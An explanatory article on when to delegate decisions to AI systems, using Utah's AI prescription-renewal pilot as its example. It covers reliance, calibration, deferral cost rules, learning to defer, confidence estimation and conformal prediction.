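# Delegating decisions to AI systems: when to trust automated predictions and how to keep oversight

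## What does it mean to delegate a decision to an AI system?

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting the system make it without a person reviewing the answer first. For decades, software has informed the decisions of lenders, doctors and public officials, usually by giving them a score or warning to weigh. As AI systems have become more capable, organisations increasingly have to choose which decisions the software should make, which it should only advise on and which it should leave to people. Much of the research on this choice comes from human–computer interaction and machine learning, but some of its basic ideas come from older studies of cockpits and process plants.

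Prescription renewal is one example of a decision that can be delegated to an AI system. Suppose a patient with high blood pressure runs out of tablets and asks for another 90 days' supply. In October 2025, Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Doctronic handles such requests. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle. The software checks a shared database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

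### Four ways to divide the work

The physician can decide alone, as physicians did before the pilot, but this doesn't always involve a thorough review. According to Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions.

Alternatively, in an advised decision, the physician sees the software's recommendation and then makes the final choice. Utah's pilot started this way, with a licensed physician reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the rest. So in about 65 of every 1,000 requests, a physician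 held up a renewal that the software would have sent. A second physician looked at these cases and saw no need for the extra information in most of them, so not all were AI errors. When the software declined to renew, physicians thought it overly cautious 31% of the time. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing.

In a third arrangement, the software decides most cases and passes the rest to a physician. This is called deferral, or escalation in the Utah documents. Starting in the pilot's second phase, the software may send renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review them afterwards. It must still defer when it finds conflicting information, a newer prescription with a different dose, or clinical complexity above a preset threshold. Patients and pharmacists can also insist on a physician. The arrangement is called selective automation when deferral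 depends on the system's own confidence, with the AI deciding high-confidence cases and people deciding the rest.

Finally, the AI can decide alone, without passing any case to a person. An email spam filter comes close. Utah has not proposed this for prescriptions. Even in the third phase, which has the lightest oversight, physicians would check 5–10% of renewals each month and handle the escalated cases.

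Delegation begins only with the third of these arrangements, a distinction that mattered a good deal in the dispute over Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the immediate suspension of the pilot. Officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill decision. A month earlier, a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), had described the pilot as permitting an autonomous AI agent to renew prescriptions. Both descriptions were fair, because the pilot was still in a phase with physician review but was heading for one in which the AI would renew prescriptions autonomously.

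Authority to decide is also separate from responsibility for the result, so a physician may be responsible for a decision that he or she never saw. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, whether that physician approved the order personally or only set the protocol that the software follows.

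### Before the answer, after the answer, and by rule

People use "relying on AI" to mean both delegating a case before seeing the AI's answer and adopting an answer after seeing it. Someone who delegates beforehand has only indirect evidence, such as the system's record on similar cases and a guess at their own chances of being right. Someone who has seen the answer can inspect it and compare it with their own judgement. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed both choices in the same people. Over 24 matches of a question-answering game, 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents and chose when and how to use them. The players made 387 decisions about delegating a question before seeing an answer and 1,440 about adopting a suggestion they had read. Findings about one choice may not apply to the other, because a player who is good at spotting bad answers may be poor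 at predicting which questions will produce them.

*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) compares delegating a prediction without first seeing the AI's to choosing between two gambles. The person's prediction and the AI's each have an uncertain accuracy on the case at hand, and a rational person picks whichever seems more likely to be accurate. The AI's performance on an unrelated task should make no difference. To test this, the researchers had 611 people play a farmer predicting how much water two fictional crops would need. Participants had a useful rule of thumb for the easy crop but had to work out their own for the hard one. They could delegate either prediction to an AI system whose accuracy the researchers varied by crop. When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, participants delegated the easy crop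 less often, even though the AI's predictions for it were the best possible. Errors on the easy crop, if anything, made participants more willing to delegate the hard one. People apparently delegate partly on a general impression of a system, and that impression can mislead them about the task at hand.

In both experiments people chose case by case. Organisations more often adopt a delegation policy, a rule stating which cases go to the AI, which go to a person, and what that person can see. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, for example, originally listed 192 permitted drugs and named the conditions that force a deferral. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stresses that exclusions are fixed in advance in each agreement "rather than left to anyone's judgment in the moment". A newer Utah pilot covers a different kind of decision, first prescriptions for acne. The company Nolla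 Health may issue these only to adults, only for creams and other topical treatments, and only from preapproved treatment pathways, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports.

A policy can draw on far more evidence than one physician has about one request, but any mistake in it is repeated. If the list wrongly includes a drug, every patient taking that drug is exposed until somebody changes the list (Utah has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's). Which decisions should go to the AI system depends on how often people and the system each make mistakes and how serious those mistakes are. A handover moves a whole class of decisions from people to an AI system. It is a bigger step than delegating any single decision because afterwards nobody looks at most of the cases.

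### Trust and reliance

Trust is usually defined, roughly, as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty, a definition from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of trust in automation. Reliance is the observable act of using the system or following its advice. People's trust in a system often doesn't match their reliance on it. A physician may distrust the software and follow it anyway because forty requests are waiting, while a patient may say they trust it a lot and still ask for a human. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that asking people how much they trust a system does not show whether they rely on it well.

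Appropriate reliance on an AI system means telling its right answers from its wrong ones and acting accordingly. A person who agrees with a correct recommendation may already have had the same idea, so agreement alone does not show appropriate reliance. Only cases where the person's first judgement differs from the AI's answer are informative.

| Physician's first judgement | AI's recommendation | Physician's final decision | Name |
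|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Appropriate reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Appropriate self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Over-reliance |

Over-reliance means following the AI when the person's own judgement was better, and under-reliance means rejecting it when the AI was better. Some researchers use the terms more broadly and count any acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance, even when the person had made the same mistake unaided. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments used the broad definition and ten used the narrower one, so rates of over-reliance from different papers are often not comparable.

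Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 that follow from the narrower usage. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first two rows in which the person switched. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the last two rows in which the person did not switch.

Together the ratios determine whether a person and an AI achieve complementarity, meaning that they perform better jointly than the better of the two does alone. Suppose that out of 1,000 renewal requests, a physician alone would get 100 wrong and the AI alone would get 80 wrong, including 20 on which both make the same mistake. The physician alone is wrong on 80 requests, and the AI alone is wrong on 60. A physician who always follows the AI makes its 80 errors. One who switches in three quarters of the cases where switching would help, and holds firm in three quarters of those where it would hurt, makes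 20 errors by failing to switch and 15 by switching wrongly. With the 20 shared errors, the total is 55, which beats both. If each ratio falls to one half, the total is 40 + 30 + 20 = 90, which is worse than the AI alone. Complementarity therefore requires that the person and the AI err on different cases and that the person can tell, to some extent, which of them is right. In the study by Gor and colleagues, quiz players and AI together outperformed either alone, although the players still made avoidable mistakes, both by switching when they should have held firm and by holding firm when they should have switched.

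All of this assumes that the person forms a judgement first, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review collected one before showing any advice. A person who delegates a decision makes no first judgement to compare, so whether delegating was over-reliance depends on who was more likely to be right, given what one could have known at the time. If an AI system is right on 95% of a certain kind of case and a physician would be right on 85%, the physician has not over-relied by delegating a case that the system gets wrong.

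### Calibration

Comparing the two chances requires an estimate of the probability that the AI's answer on a given case is right, called its predicted reliability. These estimates are useful only to the extent that they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers given an 80% probability should be right. The invented figures below compare two systems that assign the same probabilities to the same 1,000 requests.

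| Stated probability of being right | Requests | Right answers, well-calibrated system | Right answers, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 594 (99%) | 570 (95%) |
| 90% | 300 | 270 (90%) | 240 (80%) |
| 70% | 100 | 70 (70%) | 50 (50%) |

Suppose a clinic delegates only the requests marked 99%. With the first system, it should expect six errors among the 600. With the second, it gets 30, and it could not tell this from the stated probabilities. Good calibration is not enough, though. The first system is right on 934 of the 1,000 requests, so it could mark every request 93.4% and remain calibrated on average, but this would not help the clinic decide which requests to delegate.

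Writers on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, also call a person's trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People can trust a well-calibrated system too much or too little, and they can have calibrated trust in a badly calibrated one.

### Where the ideas come from

Engineers were asking which tasks to give to machines long before machine learning. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale running from full human control to a computer that acts and ignores the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, turned it into a framework for deciding what to automate and how far. On their version of the scale, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. Utah's first phase is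 close to level 5 and its second is close to level 7. Parasuraman and his colleagues also rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This improves on a single scale, which critics have faulted for implying that every gain in automation must reduce human control. Doctronic's software takes the patient's history and checks for drug interactions in every phase, but who makes the choice changes from phase to phase.

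Policy debates tend to use cruder terms. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until that person approves, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. If the person is "off the loop", or "out of the loop", nobody is in a position to intervene in time. These terms describe where approval comes in the process, but not how much thought goes into it. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare during the first phase that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". Evidence is needed to show whether such approval works as a check. Review after the fact is a weak form of being on the loop, because the patient may already have the tablets. In Utah's second phase, the pharmacist is the person best placed to stop a bad renewal.

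The terms over-reliance and under-reliance have similar origins. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning overreliance that leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions, from disuse, meaning neglect of automation. Lee and See's review later proposed that designers aim for trust that matches the system's capability, a goal that has lasted. Meeting it may require lowering trust as well as raising it.

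Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing about process plants and flight decks, observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator still leaves that operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are rarely the easy ones. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes her point that automation can make the hard parts of a task harder by "taking away the easy parts of the task". The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at and would be useless if they had to take over.

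Nolla Health hopes that its acne software will free dermatologists for complex and higher-risk patients. On Bainbridge's account, that would also make their job harder. A physician in the third phase of Utah's renewal pilot would see the escalated cases and a small monthly sample of the rest, and would have to stay familiar with ordinary renewals while handling very few of them.

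## When is it better to hand a case to the AI than to a person?

The basic rule compares expected costs. Let C be the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of having a person handle the case. If the AI decides, the expected cost is C times its chance of being wrong. If a person decides, it is C times the person's chance of being wrong, plus c. A case should therefore go to a person only if

(person's chance of being right − AI's chance of being right) × C > c

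Suppose a wrong decision on a prescription renewal costs $1,000 and a physician's review costs $20. If the physician would be right 98% of the time and the AI 97%, review saves $10 on average in avoided errors, which is less than it costs, so the AI should decide. If the physician would be right 85% of the time and the AI 70%, review saves $150 on average, so the physician should decide. A low chance that the AI is right is not in itself a reason to give the case to the physician. If the AI would be right 70% of the time and the physician 71%, the AI should still decide, because review would again save only $10.

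The rule can save a lot over a whole caseload. The well-calibrated system in the previous section gave its decisions a 99% chance of being right on 600 requests, 90% on 300 and 70% on 100. If it decides every request, it makes 66 errors, which cost 66,000. A physician who is right on 95% of each group makes 50 errors, and the cost of 1,000 reviews brings the total to 70,000. Under the rule, the AI decides the 600 and the physician decides the other 400. Together they make 26 errors, and the total, including reviews, falls to 34,000. Much of that saving depends on the physician doing well on the requests where the AI does badly. If the 100 hardest requests are also hard for the physician, who gets only 71% of them right, the AI should decide those too.

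The rule assumes that both chances are known, although estimating the AI's is a separate problem. It also assumes that people work equally well however the cases are divided, and that the person and the AI have the same goal.

### When one kind of mistake is worse

Renewing an unsafe prescription (a miss) can put a patient in hospital, while refusing a safe one (a false alarm) usually means a delay and a phone call. Suppose a miss counts as 5,000 units of harm and a false alarm as 100. If the AI estimates a 1% chance that a particular renewal is unsafe, the expected harm is 50 from renewing and 99 from refusing. The AI would therefore renew, and it would be right 99% of the time.

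The physician in this example catches 80% of unsafe requests but also refuses 5% of safe ones, so she is right about 95% of the time. On average, her misses add 10 to the loss from each case, her false alarms add about 5 and her time adds 20, for a total of about 35. She should take the case even though she is less accurate than the AI, because most of her mistakes are false alarms, which do less harm than misses.

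The same calculation for other levels of risk shows that she should handle requests with an estimated risk between about 0.6% and 6.8%. The AI should renew requests below that range and refuse those above it. The AI's prediction is least certain when the risk is 50%, but such a request still falls well outside her range because refusing it is clearly the better choice.

### Chow's reject rule

An early version of the rule was for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to answer. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) derived the best policy for such a system and worked out how its error rate falls as it rejects more examples. Each rejection carries a fixed penalty, whatever happens to the example afterwards. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) summarises the result as a rule that the system should answer only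 when it is at least 1 − c confident, where c is the penalty for rejecting as a fraction of the penalty for an error.

If a physician's time costs 20 per case and an error costs 1,000, the basic rule, which assumes that the reviewer never makes mistakes, leaves a case to the AI only when the AI is at least 98% reliable on it. The rule would therefore send the physician the request on which she is 98% reliable and the AI 97%. This would lose 10 on average, because her time and expected errors cost 40, while the AI's expected errors cost 30. For a physician who is right on 95% of every kind of case, passing a case on costs 50 for her expected errors plus 20 for her time, so the threshold drops to 93%.

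*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system's probabilities are exact. In its tests on remote-sensing images, a separate threshold for each class gave a better trade-off between errors and rejections than Chow's single threshold.

The cost of review can also rise when reviewers are busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models this with a queue. The system should defer when the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the cost of review plus the extra waiting that one more case will cause. Suppose an AI error costs 1,000, a review costs 20, and each hour of waiting costs 5. The expert is always right and clears one case an hour. With nobody waiting, a referral costs 25, so the AI should keep any case it is at least 97.5% likely to get right. A case that joins nine others waits ten hours, so the referral costs 70 and the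 threshold falls to 93%. This example leaves out delays to later cases, which the full calculation includes. In tests on medical exam questions, a policy that ignored the queue did much worse once the experts could no longer keep up.

So a clinic that sets its threshold on a quiet day will refer too many cases on a busy one. Lowering the threshold means accepting more AI errors when staff are overloaded, and a clinic might reasonably prefer to hire another physician.

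### Learning to defer

Chow's rule does not account for the abilities of whoever receives the rejected case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. It would normally pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty and pass on more of the illnesses the doctor knows well. Their approach, which they called learning to defer, reduces to Chow's kind of rejection when the person's expected loss is the same on every example.

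The aim is to minimise the errors of the whole system, counting a past case as an error if the model answered it wrongly or deferred to a person who got it wrong. Mozannar and Sontag proved that when all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to give the model's most probable answer unless the person is at least as likely to be right on that case. Adding a penalty for consulting the person gives the basic rule again.

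There are several ways to train such a system. The simplest of those Madras and colleagues tried sets two thresholds on an existing model's score and defers everything between them, much like the band of risky renewals above. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more possible answer. A neural network divides a total of 1 among the real answers and "defer", and training adjusts it to reduce this loss on past cases:

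loss = −log(share of the correct answer) − e × log(share of "defer")

Here e is 1 if the expert got that case right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore always raises the share of the correct answer, but raises the share of "defer" only on cases like those the expert gets right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each answer's share becomes proportional to its chance of being right, and the share of "defer" becomes proportional to the expert's chance of being right. The best policy compares these same chances. If the best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has an 85% chance, the answer's share is 0.70/1.85, or 0.38, and the share of "defer" is 0.85/1.85, or 0.46. The case goes to the expert because "defer" has the larger share.

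A more obvious method is to train one model to be as accurate as possible, train a second to predict when the expert will be right, and give each case to whichever of the first model and the expert is more likely to be right. That also leads to the best policy if the models are flexible enough. A limited model, however, may fit the cases it will decide less well because it is also trained to fit cases that will go to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases that a simple model cannot fit at once. If the expert classifies the larger group perfectly, the model should be fitted to the smaller one, which happens only if it learns to classify and to defer together.

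All of this requires records of human decisions. An ordinary classifier learns from cases paired with correct answers, but a deferral model also needs a person's decisions on the same cases. The first phase of Utah's renewal pilot produced many physicians' decisions, but the physicians had already seen the software's recommendation, so the records do not show how they would have done without it.

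Such records are expensive to collect for every member of staff, and they go out of date when staff change. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, trained a single model to infer an expert's habits from a few past decisions and then generate artificial records for the rest of the data. With more examples per expert, deferral quickly came close to performing as well as it did with complete records. But the ten experts were simulated. On two of the three image sets, each expert labelled eight of ten categories perfectly and always got the other two wrong, a pattern that is unlikely in real physicians.

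A system that learns while in use may get feedback on the AI's accuracy only from the cases it refers to an expert. If the AI gets lucky on early cases of some kind, the system may stop referring that kind and never get the feedback that would correct its overestimate of the AI. Saketos and colleagues address this by using a deliberately low estimate of the AI's reliability until experts have reviewed enough cases.

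### Good probabilities are not enough

Records of past decisions are needed even if the person and the AI can each give a well-calibrated probability. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that it isn't safe to follow whichever is more confident, or to use any similar policy, based on those probabilities alone.

The invented figures below describe two clinics, each with 100 renewal requests. The AI and the physician each estimate every request's chance of being unsafe at either 10% or 60%. Deciding alone, either would renew at 10% and refuse at 60%.

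| AI's probability | Physician's probability | Requests | Unsafe in clinic A | Unsafe in clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 70 | 0 | 6 |
| 10% | 60% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 60% | 10% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 4 | 10 |

The AI and the physician are both perfectly calibrated in both clinics. In clinic A, for instance, the AI gives 80 requests a 10% chance of being unsafe, and 8 of them are. It gives the other 20 a 60% chance, and 12 of them are. Working alone, each makes 16 errors in each clinic.

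Following the more confident party means renewing whenever the two disagree. This leads to 10 errors in clinic B, an improvement on 16, but 22 in clinic A, which is worse than either party alone. The more cautious policy of refusing whenever they disagree reverses the results, with 10 errors in clinic A and 22 in clinic B. Someone who saw only the probabilities could not tell which clinic they were in.

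An individually calibrated probability may be badly wrong once the other party's view is known. In clinic A, the AI is right on 90% of all the requests to which it gives a 10% risk, but on only 20% of those where the physician disagrees. It would therefore be wrong to use 90% in the basic rule for the requests where they disagree.

The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions in which every error counts equally, and policies that use a fixed rule to turn the stated probabilities into an answer. The two parties' errors may be related in any way. Under those conditions, any policy that never does worse than the less accurate party must in effect always follow the same party. Averaging the probabilities, following the more confident party and, with more than two parties, majority voting can therefore each do worse than the least accurate party. They may still work well in a particular place, as in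 clinic B. The result also depends on how one counts errors. If the aim is a probability with a small squared error, averaging never gives a larger error than the worse party's.

Collaboration keeps its guarantee if one party decides every case and the other may overrule it only when certain, which means a calibrated probability of 0% or 100%, so 95% isn't enough. In practice this suits errors that anyone can recognise, such as a renewal for a drug that the policy forbids. Wider collaboration requires some knowledge of how the parties' errors are correlated. Learning to defer gets this from past cases where both the human decision and the correct answer are known.

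Even good records aren't enough when the person relies on information the system lacks. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show that a deferral policy must be able to identify the cases on which each party is better, which is impossible without that information. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of 1,000 patient requests. The physician is right on 99% of the 300 from patients she knows well and 80% of the rest, or about 86% overall. A system with no record of whom she knows will give every request to the AI, which will get 100 wrong. If she took the 300 herself, there would be 73 errors in total, so it makes sense to let her choose which requests to take.

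### When people cannot tell cases apart

A person choosing what to delegate lacks some relevant information herself. She may know how urgently she needs a product but not how its price has been moving, while a shopping agent has the price data but only a rough estimate of her needs. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies how to build an AI system for someone in this position. When several cases look the same to her, she has to delegate all of them or none.

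In the main example, each case has a correct number, such as the most the person should pay for an item. The person can identify the case's row in a table, and the machine can identify its column. All 16 combinations of row and column are equally likely, and the penalty for an error is the square of its size.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
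| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Without help, the person does best by choosing the average of each row. She is always right in row 3, but in each of the other rows she chooses 12, and her average loss there is 272. A machine designed to be as accurate as possible on its own chooses the average of each column, which is 14, 12, 40 and 10. Its average loss is 70 in rows 1 and 4, 78 in row 2 and 590 in row 3. She therefore delegates every row except row 3, and together their average loss is 54.5.

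The designer can cut the joint loss from 54.5 to 5.3 by leaving row 3 out of the averages, because that row raises the machine's answers even though the machine never handles it. The answers then become about 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0. But if the redesigned machine handled all four rows alone, its loss would be about 268, against 202 for the original. An organisation that bought the machine with the better score on a general test would therefore buy the original, which works less well as a delegate. Greenwood and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much worse the best standalone machine can perform as a delegate than a machine designed for delegation.

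Finding the best design is hard because the designer must decide which groups of cases the machine should handle, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method for solving every instance is known or likely to exist. Efficient methods exist for some simpler versions, such as when either the person or the machine has only a few pieces of information that the other lacks.

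Designers might instead release a general-purpose system, watch where people use it, retrain it on those cases and repeat. This process always reaches a stable result, but the system can end up with the wrong specialism. In one example, it does nearly the opposite of what the best system would do. In simulations with simple linear tasks, the results were usually close to the best possible, so the method may be good enough in practice. A company that tries to maximise use of its product, however, can end up with a system that is far from the most useful one.

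The analysis assumes that people know, for each group of cases they can recognise, whether they or the machine would do better. The crop-watering experiment in the previous section gives some reason to doubt this, because participants delegated the easy crop less often after seeing errors on the hard one.

### Choosing an answer or combining information

Apart from those that merge two probabilities, every policy so far uses either the AI's answer or the person's, which can waste what the other one knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four answers is right. The AI has the first fact, perhaps from a patient's vital signs, and the expert has the second, perhaps from talking to the patient. Each can narrow the four answers down to two and must then guess, so each is right half the time.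 Dividing the cases between them still gives 50% accuracy. If the expert tells the AI the second fact, the AI can be right every time.

The expert's time still costs something, so the basic rule still applies, but with the accuracy of the combined answer in place of the person's. If an error costs 1,000, and the AI would be right 70% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the expert's information, asking the expert is worth up to 200.

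The gains were smaller on real chest X-rays. Pugnana and colleagues trained models to predict whether a patient was healthy, using doctors' past readings of about 4,400 images. Giving the model a simulated doctor's verdict worked no better than deferring to that doctor. Giving it the share of doctors who had reported each of four conditions improved accuracy by up to about 5%, but the system beat the expert alone only when it received expert help on at least 95% of the images, so it saved almost no work. The shares also pooled the opinions of at least three doctors, which may account for some of the improvement.

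Combining the AI's prediction with a person's can also count the same evidence twice. A common method multiplies the AI's probability for each answer by the probability that the person would respond as they did if that answer were true. This is correct only if, for any given true answer, the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the method on nearly 29,000 classifications by people who had looked at the same photographs as the AI, and the best-calibrated AI never produced the best combined prediction. In a test with skin lesions, where a simulated person knew only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated AI did produce the best combined prediction.

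Such separate information may be uncommon. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how human and AI errors must be related for the two together to outperform either alone. It finds that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on a range of real forecasting questions, and that prompting them to make different mistakes from people had little effect.

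## How is an AI system's reliability on a case predicted, and when does the prediction fail?

Every rule in the previous section depends on the AI's chance of being right on a particular case. Nobody can observe that chance, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Developers instead look for a score that tends to be higher when the system is right, and use past cases with known outcomes to convert it into a probability.

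### Where the score comes from

A classifier, which picks from a fixed list of answers, gives each answer a score, and the scores add up to 1. The highest score serves as its confidence. If renewal software gives "renew" 0.92, "refuse" 0.05 and "order a test" 0.03, its confidence is 92%.

Language models write their answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. Developers can score a model's confidence by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in its answer. This score partly reflects wording, though. If "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" are equally good answers, the model splits the probability between them and looks less certain than it is. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found that the score worked much better when they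 averaged over the answer alone, leaving out the formatting and explanation around it.

A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is, on a scale from 0 to 100. Developers can also ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. If eight of ten answers agree, the raw score is 80%. Repeating the question multiplies the computation needed, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look reliable.

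Finally, developers can train a second model to predict the first one's errors. They mark a large set of the first model's past answers right or wrong and train the second model to distinguish them. The second model may read only the text of each question and answer. If developers have access to the first model's internals, it may instead read the numbers inside the network at the end of the answer. Alves and Vermeersch built a predictor that reads these internal numbers and has just 2,305 adjustable weights.

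### Recalibration

Raw confidence scores are often too high or too low. A clinic could test for this by checking 1,000 of its software's past answers and grouping them by stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Past requests | Right answers | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| 85% | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| 70% | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The clinic now reads 95% confidence as 90% and corrects the other values in the table the same way. This is called recalibration by binning, and it can change what the clinic delegates. If the clinic's policy is to delegate only requests with at least 95% confidence, it would have delegated half of its requests before recalibration and would delegate none afterward.

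The average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, weighted by the number of requests in each confidence bin, is 7.5 percentage points here. This is called the expected calibration error, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it depends partly on the choice of bin boundaries. Platt scaling and temperature scaling avoid bins by fitting a smooth curve. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of Alves and Vermeersch's internal-state predictor from 22 points to less than 1.

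### Calibration and discrimination

*CALIBER* (2026) warns against relying on calibration error alone, because a calibrated system can still give every case the same confidence. Choosing which cases to delegate also requires discrimination, meaning that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and a system that gives every case 80% confidence scores 0.5, no better than assigning confidence at random.

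Alves and Vermeersch measured both properties on 10,705 answers from a small open model, of which 81% were right. They also worked out how many answers each method could automate if the automated ones had to be 95% accurate.

| Source of the confidence score | AUROC | Calibration error before recalibration | Answers automated at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model reading internal state | 0.88 | 22 points | 62% |
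| Best second model reading text | 0.80 | 30 points | 23% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 11 points | 15% |
| Same model judging its answer in a separate step | 0.72 | 7 points | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 7 points | 0% |

The two methods with the smallest calibration errors were the worst at picking out answers to automate. Their scores clustered near the model's overall accuracy, so they looked about right on average. Recalibration brought every method's calibration error down to 2 points or less but could not improve how any method ranked the answers.

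Other work also finds that stated confidence is a weak predictor of correctness. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for a separate calibrated measure. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) finds that token probabilities and agreement in meaning discriminate better than confidence expressed in words.

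Yet Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found the reverse for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Their agents researched hard questions on the web, and the confidence the agents stated at the end had an average AUROC of 0.85, well above that of token probabilities. Stated confidence also outperformed agreement among eight attempts on both web-search benchmarks, but not on a set of expert exam questions. No method is best everywhere, so an organisation has to test the candidate methods on its own kind of case.

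### Conformal prediction

Recalibration gives a best estimate of the chance that an answer is right, but no guarantee. Conformal prediction returns a set of all the answers that remain plausible, and guarantees that such sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

To set the threshold, the clinic takes 99 past requests that the software wasn't trained on and looks up the share the software gave to the right answer on each. It ranks these shares from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.15. For each new request, the set includes every answer with a share of at least 0.15. If "renew" has 0.80, "refuse" 0.12 and "order a test" 0.08, the set contains only "renew". If the shares are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, it contains all three.

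This works because a new request from the same source is equally likely to take any of 100 positions in the ranking. In 90 of them, the share of its right answer is at or above the threshold. The set therefore contains the right answer at least 90% of the time even if the software is poor, though poor software produces larger sets.

The 90% is an average over many new requests and over the possible samples of 99, so it may not hold for a particular patient or for the requests a clinic most wants to delegate, those with only one answer in the set. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets contain one answer, and the 400 larger sets include the right answer 396 times (99%). Overall coverage would be 90% even if the single answers were right only 504 times out of 600 (84%).

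Related methods, known as risk control, set the threshold so that the error rate among the answers the system does give stays below a limit. They allow for chance error in choosing the threshold from a limited sample. Alves and Vermeersch did not allow for this. When they chose a threshold for 97% accuracy with one of their text-based predictors, accuracy on new answers was only 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly twice what they intended.

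### What an average hides

Suppose the clinic's software is right on 950 of 1,000 requests, but on only 30 of the 50 from patients with kidney disease. If it reports 95% confidence on every request, it is calibrated overall, but its accuracy on those 50 requests is 60%.

The clinic can recalibrate separately for kidney patients. But a kidney patient may also be over 80 and take six other drugs, and the figure may differ for each of these groups. This is the reference class problem. Nalisnick and colleagues describe calibration as ranging from coarse, with everybody in one group, to fine, with a group for every distinct kind of case. Finer groups describe the patient better but contain fewer past cases.

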